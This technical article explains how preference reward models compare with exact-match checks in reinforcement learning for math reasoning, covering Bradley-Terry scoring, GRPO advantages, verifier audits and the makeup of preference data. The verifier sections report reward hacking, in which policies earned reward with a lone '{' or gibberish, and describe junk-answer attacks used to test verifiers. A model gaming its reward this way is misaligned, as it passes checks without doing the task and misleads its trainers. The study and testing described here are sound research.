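# Preference reward models and exact-match rewards for reasoning: what the learned signal adds

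## The two rewards and how a model learns from them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a set of prompts, each response receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more probable. When the correct answer is already known, as in most math exercises, developers commonly use one of two rewards. An exact-match reward comes from a short program that compares the final answer with the known one. The other reward comes from a preference reward model, a second language model that scores the whole response after being trained on examples of which of two responses a judge preferred. The two rewards draw on different information, and a developer who wants a model to reason well must choose one or combine them.

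### One problem, three solutions

The model developer Skywork demonstrates its reward models with a problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits what she has equally among herself and her 2 siblings. How many does each person get? One response computes 12 − 4 = 8, 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 ÷ 3 = 3, and answers 3. Another also reaches 9 apples but leaves Jane out, divides by 2 to get 4.5, and answers 4. A hypothetical third response, "12 ÷ 4 = 3, so each person gets 3," gives the right answer with nonsensical reasoning.

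The exact-match reward needs the reference answer, which is 3. A rule pulls the final answer out of each response and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write this as

r(x, y) = 1 if ans(y) ≡ a(x), otherwise 0

where x is the prompt, y the response and a(x) the reference answer. The worked solution and the nonsense one both get 1, and the response that answers 4 gets 0. The rule ignores everything before the final answer, and it can misjudge even that, for instance when a correct answer comes in an unexpected format.

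A preference reward model takes the problem and a response, with no reference answer, and returns a single number. Skywork published scores for the first two responses from two of its models. The larger one, with 27 billion parameters, gives 0.5625 to the correct solution and −8.5 to the wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter model gives 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both score the correct solution far higher without being given the answer, 3. The two models' absolute scores for the same text have little relation to each other. A good reward model should also score "12 ÷ 4 = 3" lower than the worked solution, a distinction that exact match cannot make.

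### What a reward model's score means

A preference reward model is usually a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. Each training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Nobody supplies a target score. To get from pairs to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

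P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the choice the judge actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. On the apples problem, Skywork's larger model scores the correct solution about 9.06 higher, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 that a judge would prefer it.

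Adding a constant c to every score for one prompt changes the gap to (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c), where c cancels. The probability, the loss and the gradient therefore do not change, and c can be different for every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses. It also proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective. Because the loss determines only the differences between scores within a prompt, fitting a model to pairs gives no grounds for reading 13.7 as a good score, or for thinking that a response with a score of 5 on one problem is better than a response with a score of 3 on another.

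In practice, the leftover constant carries some information about which prompts got better answers, though nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss guarantees this. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to many prompts, each response with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent with the highest raw scores. Across six reward models, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random pick. Subtracting the mean score of other responses to the same prompt removes the constant without changing the rankings within each prompt. Selecting by these adjusted scores instead lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on preference pairs.

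### From a reward to a changed model

Researchers call the model in training the policy, and each response they sample from it during training a rollout. Either reward can go into the same objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL

Here KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Using exact match instead of a reward model changes only r.

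The raw reward is a poor guide to how much to change the policy. A reward of 1 is informative on a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, but not on one that it always solves. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the policy's usual reward. They make the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

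Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its estimate from a second network, the critic, which predicts the eventual reward from each point in a half-written response. Yin and colleagues use PPO for every reward they compare, and give the whole reward at the last token with no discounting. Under those settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. If the critic predicts 0.4 midway through the apples problem, the next token's advantage is +0.6 if the answer is right and −0.4 if it is wrong.

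PPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With Yin and colleagues' value of ε = 0.2, the push on a token with positive advantage stops once the token has become 20 percent more probable, and the push on a token with negative advantage stops once it has become 20 percent less probable. The limit applies afresh to each batch, so a long run can still travel far. They set β to 0, which means that their policies pay no penalty for the distance.

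The critic is expensive, since it is another large model to hold in memory. It is also hard to train when only the last token carries a reward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, does without one. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the estimate:

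advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The advantage formula works with either kind of reward. The DeepSeek review describes the group's rewards as scores from a reward model, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets each reward to 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise.

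Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the apples problem and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Other groups of eight come out like this:

| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
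|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts agree. Lambert describes a variant of GRPO that drops the division for this reason, but that variant learns less from a hard problem that only one rollout solves.

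When all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group produces no gradient apart from the KL term, and it collects rollouts with nonzero advantages in a buffer to avoid wasting updates on the rest. These groups can be common, since a policy that solves a problem 90 percent of the time gets all eight rollouts right with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent.

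A preference reward model seldom gives eight responses exactly the same score, so it would produce a gradient even when all eight are correct. Suppose four of them score 13.7 and the other four 13.6. GRPO subtracts the mean, which removes the arbitrary constant in the scores, and then divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation here is only 0.05, so a gap of 0.1 becomes advantages of +1 and −1. Exact match would give the same advantages to a group with four right answers and four wrong ones. Because GRPO discards the size of the gap, the policy learns as much from this small difference in score as from the difference between right and wrong.

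### Four scorers with similar names

Authors use "reward model" and "verifier" loosely, and a comparison between two rewards means little until it is clear which scorers it involved.

| Scorer | Needs the reference answer to score a response? | Where it comes from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | No | Training on chosen and rejected responses | A score that is comparable within a prompt |
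| Outcome reward model | No | Training on responses with correct or incorrect labels | An estimated probability that the final answer is right |
| Model-based verifier | Yes | A language model with the task of comparing answers | A judgement of whether the response agrees with the reference |
| Exact-match rule | Yes | Code that a programmer writes | 1 or 0 |

An outcome reward model also needs reference answers, but only to label its training data. After that, it estimates correctness from the problem and the response alone, typically with a prediction at every token. An output of 0.9 is supposed to mean the same thing on every problem, unlike a Bradley-Terry score of 0.9. Lambert traces outcome reward models to the paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which called its models verifiers.

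Lambert attributes much of the confusion to a hybrid method. Some researchers pair a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, label the correct one "chosen", and train on the pair with the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert classes the result as a Bradley-Terry model. That seems right, because the loss still determines the model's scores only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt, even though correctness decided every preference in the data.

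Yin and colleagues use a model-based verifier with 1.5 billion parameters for questions from many subjects, whose answers are too varied for an exact-match rule. Like the rule, the verifier compares the extracted final answer with the reference. It returns +1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it finds no final answer. "12 ÷ 4 = 3" would get the same +1 as the worked solution, because the verifier compares only the final answer.

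### How rules displaced reward models for math and code

Around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the standard recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant had three steps, which Lambert illustrates with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Developers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They then fitted a reward model to comparisons of responses to tens of thousands of prompts. Finally, they trained the language model, called the policy, against that reward model. The whole approach is named after this last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

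The term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented training recipe. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the objective, the choice of 10 over 1 matters only relative to the KL penalty. Their roughly 30,000 prompts covered grade-school math, competition math, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. As they acknowledge, others had already used answer matching to improve math skills; their contribution was to make it a regular stage in training a general assistant. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on the harder MATH benchmark, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on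 GSM8K. They still used a reward model's weights to initialize PPO's critic, because that worked best.

DeepSeek-R1 applied the method at a much larger scale in early 2025, using rule-based checks for math and test cases for code. Its developers avoided learned rewards for reasoning partly because they feared reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They still used some preference learning. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes an initial stage with checkable rewards, followed by final stages of supervised or preference-based training to improve the model's language skills. Prompts without a reference answer still need something like a reward model.

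When a program can check correctness, it is less obvious what a learned preference score adds. The group of eight rollouts with three correct contains 28 pairs. In 15 of them, one rollout is right and the other wrong, so exact match already orders them. Unless the check has made a mistake, a preference score can only agree with that order or get it wrong. The other 13 pairs are ties under exact match, so any new information about which rollout is better has to come from differences in learned score within those ties (within-verdict differences). Some of these may reflect things worth teaching, like the gap between the worked solution to the apples problem and "12 ÷ 4 = 3". Others may reflect length or formatting, and a policy that learns from them could score higher under the reward model without solving any more problems.

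## Writing an exact-match check and measuring its mistakes

Exact match is the baseline for measuring what a learned reward adds, but rule-based checks reject many correct answers. A learned reward that accepts some of those answers can beat exact match in training without carrying any information about the reasoning, and a better check might have produced the same improvement.

### From response to verdict

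A check for math problems starts by extracting the final answer. The prompt usually specifies a fixed place for it, often inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for formulas. The code takes whatever is inside the last box. A response without a box typically gets 0, however good the solution.

Next, the code normalises the answer, removing differences that have no mathematical meaning. It deletes spaces and dollar signs, replaces variant fraction commands with a single one, and may drop units. The checker in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* also loads a library that turns number words into digits, so that "three" can match 3.

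The code then tests whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. The usual method, described in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), is to parse both answers into symbolic expressions, simplify them and compare them. If the reference is (1 − p²)/3 and the policy outputs (−p² + 1)/3, the strings differ, but subtracting one expression from the other leaves 0. The check returns 1 if the test succeeds and 0 otherwise.

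Small implementation choices change the reward. PyTorch's reward code for the MATH dataset tests symbolic equivalence if the Math-Verify package is installed. Otherwise, it strips whitespace and compares strings, so two developers running the same training script could be training on different rewards.

### Right answers that fail and wrong reasoning that passes

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted wrongly rejected answers into 31 types. The most common problem was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. The last two rows below come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

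| Reference answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) | Order of an unordered list |
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval or inequality |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | Equivalent forms |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Wording |
| π/4 | 45° | Radians or degrees |
| C(n, 4) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | Equivalent forms |

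A programmer can write a rule for each of these, but every rule risks accepting a wrong answer. Sorting the numbers in an answer lets unordered lists match, but it also makes the coordinates (6,3) match (3,6), which is a different point. Dropping units lets "3 minutes" match "3 hours". Sometimes people disagree about what counts as correct. Xu and colleagues accept 1.3% when the reference answer is 1.27%, but many examiners would not.

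The check can also return 1 for a solution with bad reasoning, as it does for "12 ÷ 4 = 3" on the apples problem. Two errors may cancel, or the policy may guess correctly when the answer is probably a small whole number. An audit that labels only final answers will count such a 1 as correct, so even perfect precision would not show that the rewarded reasoning was sound.

### Auditing a check

To measure the mistakes, a developer samples responses from the policy, gets each final answer labelled right or wrong, and compares the labels with the verdicts:

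- recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers
- precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted
- false-positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

The false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. Careful labelling takes work. For *VerifyBench* (2026), a set of 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, Li, Li and colleagues had two annotators label each response and a third person review it. Language models can do most of the labelling if people check a sample. Huang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its labels with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.93.

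The denominators are easy to confuse. In *TinyV*, Xu and colleagues generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and examined 226,000 responses that a widely used rule had rejected. Of these, 87,000, or 38.5 percent, were correct. The abstract describes 38.5 percent as the share of all responses that the rule wrongly rejected, but that share is below 9 percent. The false-negative rate differs from both percentages because it is the share of correct responses that the rule rejected.

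Tao and colleagues audited several scorers on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. Three language models answered each problem, giving 750 responses. The audit motivated HERO, a training method that adds a reward model's score to the exact-match check. The counts below are based on the published percentages, which imply that 386 responses were correct and 364 were wrong. Verl is an open-source library for reinforcement learning, and AceMath-7B-RM is a math reward model that scores responses without the reference answer. Tao and colleagues counted any score at or above a threshold as an acceptance.

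| Scorer | Correct accepted (of 386) | Wrong accepted (of 364) | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: math_reward in Verl | 39 | 1 | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Rule: math_verify in Verl | 264 | 0 | 68.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Rule: Math-Verify library | 149 | 6 | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Model-based verifier: general-verifier | 191 | 23 | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 354 | 169 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
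| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 325 | 122 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 285 | 87 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 241 | 66 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

The reward model has much higher recall than math_reward, the weakest rule, but another rule, math_verify, provides most of the same gain. Switching from math_reward to math_verify accepts 225 additional correct answers and no additional wrong ones. Switching from math_verify to the reward model with a threshold of 5 accepts a net 21 additional correct answers and 87 additional wrong ones. At a threshold of 7, the reward model does worse than math_verify on every measure.

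The two rules with nearly the same name differ by 30 points of recall, so saying "we used Math-Verify" is not enough to identify a baseline. Tao and colleagues attribute the library's misses to differences such as the order of items in a list.

A fixed threshold is a somewhat unfair test of the reward model, because GRPO compares scores only among responses to the same prompt. Bradley-Terry scores can include an arbitrary constant for each problem. If AceMath's scores do, one threshold will be too strict on some problems and too lenient on others. The model could rank responses to the same problem better than these rates suggest.

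### How often rules fail on ordinary training data

People picked the HardVerify-Math problems for being awkward, so its figures overstate the trouble on a typical dataset. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four math datasets that developers use for reinforcement learning, and later added a general science dataset, WebInstruct-Verified. These are the recall rates of three rule-based checkers on responses from a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

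| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepscaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision was 0.98 or higher throughout. Huang and colleagues give 86 percent as their headline figure for average recall on math, but this matches only the average for Verl, a checker that mostly compares strings. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and average 92 and 93 percent, so parsing removes about half of the wrongful rejections. Recall also fell as the models writing the answers got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. A check that is adequate now may therefore become inadequate as the policy improves.

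### What model-based verifiers gain, and how policies exploit them

A model-based verifier can recognise that 45° equals π/4 even if no programmer anticipated the case. Huang and colleagues tested a hybrid that applies the Hugging Face rule first and sends only the answers it rejects to such a verifier. On those rejected answers, untuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had average recall of 0.49 to 0.59, while general-verifier, which its developers had fine-tuned for the task, reached 0.86.

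Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets. In the middle column below, the first row uses an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and the other two use general-verifier. The last column uses R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which they made by fine-tuning that DeepSeek model on about 20,000 verification examples. Each score is from the run's best checkpoint.

| Training data and test | Rule only | Hybrid | Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
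|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR, average of six math benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of correct leftovers that the verifier recognised in the labelled sample from 49 to 62 percent, and its precision rose 5 points to 73 percent. But the verifier did badly in training. On DeepscaleR, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o judged the policy's answers to be getting worse. The policy had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. On the science data, the trained model scored slightly below the 36.4 that Qwen2.5-7B scored before any training.

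The labelled sample could not have revealed this, because it contained ordinary attempts at problems. Reinforcement learning makes any answer that earns a reward more common, including answers that nobody trying to solve the problem would give. Huang and colleagues therefore attacked the verifiers directly by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of junk answer. Empty symbols fooled R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B 29.5 percent of the time. They fooled the untuned DeepSeek model 23.6 percent of the time, although no policy had exploited that weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were not strong enough to find it, so a stronger policy might.

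The most robust verifiers return a verdict directly, without writing out reasoning first. xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier of this type, accepted the junk answers it was tested on at most 1.1 percent of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgements. That was a single run, and xVerify also had different training data, so the output format may not fully explain the result. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on *VerifyBench*, the same verifier accepted 96 percent of correct chemistry answers but only 57 percent of correct math answers. This strictness matters less in a hybrid, since the rule has already accepted the easy cases. A different benchmark with the same name, *VerifyBench* (2025), also covers reward models that receive no reference answer.

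### Soft scores across subjects

Rules can check a smaller share of questions outside mathematics. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3 percent of their math exam questions and 45.4 percent of their questions from many college subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. They compared binary rewards with soft ones, which can take any value from 0 to 1. They call their learned scorer a reward model, but it receives the reference answer, which makes it a model-based verifier. Its soft score is roughly the probability it assigns to the response matching the reference.

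The soft version of the rule was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. Suppose the reference is "each person gets 3 apples". The answer "each person gets 4 apples" shares four of the six words and scores 0.67. The answer "3" shares one of five and scores 0.2.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, and measured accuracy in percent:

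| Reward | Math | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, binary | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Rule, soft | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier, binary | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter verifier, soft | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The verifier beat the rule with all three training algorithms that Su and colleagues tried. Soft rewards helped less reliably. They made almost no difference on math, and on the other subjects they added 3.9 points with REINFORCE, 1.9 with a second algorithm and nothing with a third. As training data grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy with the binary rule fell from 58.2 to 51.7 on math and from 26.2 to 16.9 on the other subjects, while accuracy with the verifier rose on both.

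Some of this gap comes from a poor rule, which tested whether the reference appeared in the answer. The math references averaged 34 to 54 words, and a policy will seldom reproduce that much text exactly. The evaluation also favoured the verifier. Su and colleagues trained it to imitate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and then used the same model to grade the test answers, so a policy could gain by learning which answers that model marks correct. However, they found that its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The verifier received only the last step of each solution, so a soft score of 0.7 expresses doubt about whether the answer matches, not a preference for one line of reasoning over another.

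### What a 30 percent false-negative rate does to a group of eight

In the earlier example of eight rollouts with three correct, GRPO with a perfect check gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Now suppose the check rejects each correct answer independently with probability 0.3 and never accepts a wrong one.

| Correct rollouts accepted | Probability | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if correct but rejected |
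|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | +1.29 | – |
| 2 | 44% | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 19% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 3% | – | 0 |

In 63 percent of such groups, training pushes down at least one correct solution and pushes up the accepted ones too much. Averaged over all the cases, a correct rollout's advantage is +0.99 instead of +1.29. The direction is still right, but the policy learns about a quarter less from the group. The effect is worse on hard problems. If only one rollout in eight is correct, the check has a 30 percent chance of rejecting it, in which case the policy learns nothing from the group.

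Easy problems have the opposite trouble. If all eight rollouts are correct, a perfect check produces no gradient, but this one accepts all eight only 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸). If it rejects two, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, even though all eight are correct.

Real rejections are not independent, since they depend on how the policy writes its answers. If the check rejects degrees and accepts radians, the policy will learn to write radians, and its training reward will rise with no improvement in its mathematics. But if the check rejects every natural way of writing a problem's answer, the policy cannot learn from that problem.

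### Which advantages a better check could supply

Xu and colleagues measured how much of this can be repaired. Early in one training run, their rule found no correct rollout for 50 percent of prompts, compared with 35 percent when language models labelled the rollouts. They trained TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, to recheck the answers that the rule rejects. Adding it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 58.6 to 68.7 percent, but the average gain on three more conventional benchmarks was only 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and 1.6 on the others. These conditions favoured TinyV, because the training problems were ones where the rule was known to fail.

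When a preference reward model beats exact match mainly on problems whose answers are hard to match, or on prompts where the rule wrongly gave every answer zero, the gain probably comes from making up for a faulty check, so a better check should be tried first. A fair comparison would include a third policy, trained with a parser-based rule and a verifier that has been shown to reject junk answers. It would also grade every policy's test answers with the same audited check. Faulty checks affect benchmarks as well as training runs. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports re-scoring all 3,751 models on a public leaderboard because the old math check was faulty.

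A repaired exact-match check still gives all eight rollouts a zero on the 35 percent of prompts where none was correct, and a one on prompts where all are correct. It also still needs a reference answer and doesn't assess the reasoning. If a preference reward model still helps in those cases, the improvement must come from something other than catching the check's mistakes.

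## Choosing preference pairs, and what a reward model learns from them

Whether a preference reward model can improve on a sound exact-match check depends largely on its training pairs. Some developers ask people or other models which of two responses is better overall. Others pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, which seems a natural choice for reasoning. In the ideal case, a reward model trained on these correctness pairs learns only to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which the exact-match check already does.

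### Preferences between whole responses

The Skywork models that scored the apples problem learned from general preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, assembled 81,973 pairs from public datasets:

| Source | Pairs | Judge | What sets the chosen response apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People | A higher helpfulness rating |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 | The rejected response reads well but contains an error |
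| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People | It refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one |
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, an older reward model | The highest score among five responses, against the lowest |

Magpie supplies 29,657 math pairs (36 percent of the collection) and 8,193 coding pairs (10 percent). *AceMath* (2024), which introduced the AceMath reward models, gives Skywork's math share as 50 percent, but that is the share within Magpie alone. Each pair joins the solutions that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest, and nobody checked the answers when forming the pairs. If both solutions are right, the label reflects whatever else ArmoRM rewards. ArmoRM also showed a visible bias toward responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, often scoring them above those from 70-billion-parameter ones, so Liu and colleagues lowered the small model's scores by hand before selecting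 pairs.

A worse flaw affects the Magpie Ultra subset, which makes up about 30 percent of the collection and is mostly math and code. According to *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, every rejected response in the subset contains a stray formatting token that the chosen responses lack. A reward model can rank all of these pairs correctly by detecting the token, without learning any mathematics.

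Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 96.1 percent on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but only 54.7 percent on the math part of RM-Bench, where guessing gets 50. The stray token probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since several reward models trained on other data also score below 60 on RM-Bench math. Writing style also matters. In RewardBench's math pairs, a human wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one, and the human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed. RewardMath, a later benchmark, compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones, all written by models. *AceMath* lists Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model at 96.9 percent on RewardBench and 22.2 percent on RewardMath, where guessing gets 10.

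A reward model can still learn a good deal about correctness from general preferences if the judges check whether responses are correct. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the Bradley-Terry loss and changed the data. People labelled pairs using search engines and, for code, a language model that ran it. Language models then labelled many more, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. Finally, an automatic stage accepted existing labels that matched the current reward model's preferences and sent most of the others to the language models. This produced 26 million training pairs. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of whether reward models prefer correct responses, the new 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.4, compared with 62.5 for its predecessor.

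The checking seems to have mattered more than having a human involved. In a small experiment on the first round of labelling, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and tools raised it by 3.2.

### Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions

AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model in the HardVerify-Math audit, and its 72-billion-parameter version learned only from whether responses were correct. Their developers started with about 350,000 math problems and used answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as references. Fourteen language models each wrote four responses per problem, and a rule-based checker marked each response correct or incorrect. The developers kept six responses per problem, always including both correct and incorrect ones. After they added shorter solutions and solutions from their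 own models, the set covered 356,000 problems.

The loss is computed over every pair of one correct and one incorrect response. If k of a problem's six responses are correct, there are k × (6 − k) such pairs. With three correct, the loss includes 9 of the 15 possible pairs and leaves out the 6 whose responses share a verdict. Every preference in the data is therefore about correctness, although a mistake by GPT-4o mini or the checker can reverse one.

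The checker had rejected some correct answers. To reduce the effect of these errors, the developers ranked the responses with an existing math reward model, then drew correct responses from the top 14 and incorrect ones from the bottom 14. They expected a wrongly rejected solution to usually rank high. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy on their benchmark only slightly, from 67.07 to 67.41 percent.

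### Why an ideal model would only repeat the verdict

Take one prompt, and suppose the training data compare every correct response with every incorrect one. In a fraction e of the comparisons, the label is the wrong way round, and e is the same whichever two responses are involved. Let d be the score of a correct response minus the score of an incorrect one. The average Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

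L(d) = −(1 − e) · log σ(d) − e · log σ(−d)

Its derivative is σ(d) − (1 − e), which is zero when σ(d) = 1 − e. The best gap is therefore

d = log((1 − e) / e)

With e = 0.05, the gap is log 19, or about 2.94. The gap shrinks as labels get noisier, from 4.60 at e = 0.01 to 1.39 at e = 0.2.

The same gap applies to every correct-incorrect pair. If one incorrect response scores 0, every correct response has to score 2.94, because the data compare each of them with that same response. All the correct responses therefore tie. By the same argument, so do all the incorrect ones. The best-fitting score is

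r(x, y) = b(x) + 2.94 × verdict

where b(x) is the arbitrary constant for the prompt. GRPO's normalisation removes both b(x) and the 2.94, so every rollout gets the same advantage as under exact match. A developer would have trained a large model to reproduce a short program.

With no label errors, the loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−d)), where e here is the base of the natural logarithm. It keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so no finite gap minimizes it. The order among correct responses is then undetermined. If the incorrect responses score −10, one correct response can score 10 and another 12, or the reverse, with practically no effect on the loss. Any order among them in a trained model comes from its initial weights and from when training stopped.

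Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found a related problem in their theory of how well a neural network can recover the true scores. Their bound on the error in the difference between two responses' scores has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is close to the probability of preferring one response to the other. The bound becomes useless as p approaches 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality, but a right answer and a wrong one often differ much more in quality.

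### Why a real model still separates correct responses

The ideal solution requires information about which responses are correct. A real reward model does not have the reference answer, so it has to estimate correctness from what it can detect in the text.

Extending the derivation shows what it would learn. Suppose that, among responses that look alike to the model, a share q carries the label "correct". Take response A from a group with share qA and response B from a group with share qB, and suppose their labels are independent. The two form a training pair only if their labels differ. A is the chosen one with probability qA(1 − qB), and B with probability qB(1 − qA). The best score gap is the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities:

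r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(qA / (1 − qA)) − log(qB / (1 − qB))

So the score is the log-odds that a response of this kind is labeled correct, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Suppose 99 percent of solutions that resemble the careful one for the apples problem are correct, but only 30 percent of those that resemble "12 ÷ 4 = 3, so each person gets 3" are. The log-odds are then 4.60 and −0.85, so the two scores differ by 5.44 even though both answers are correct.

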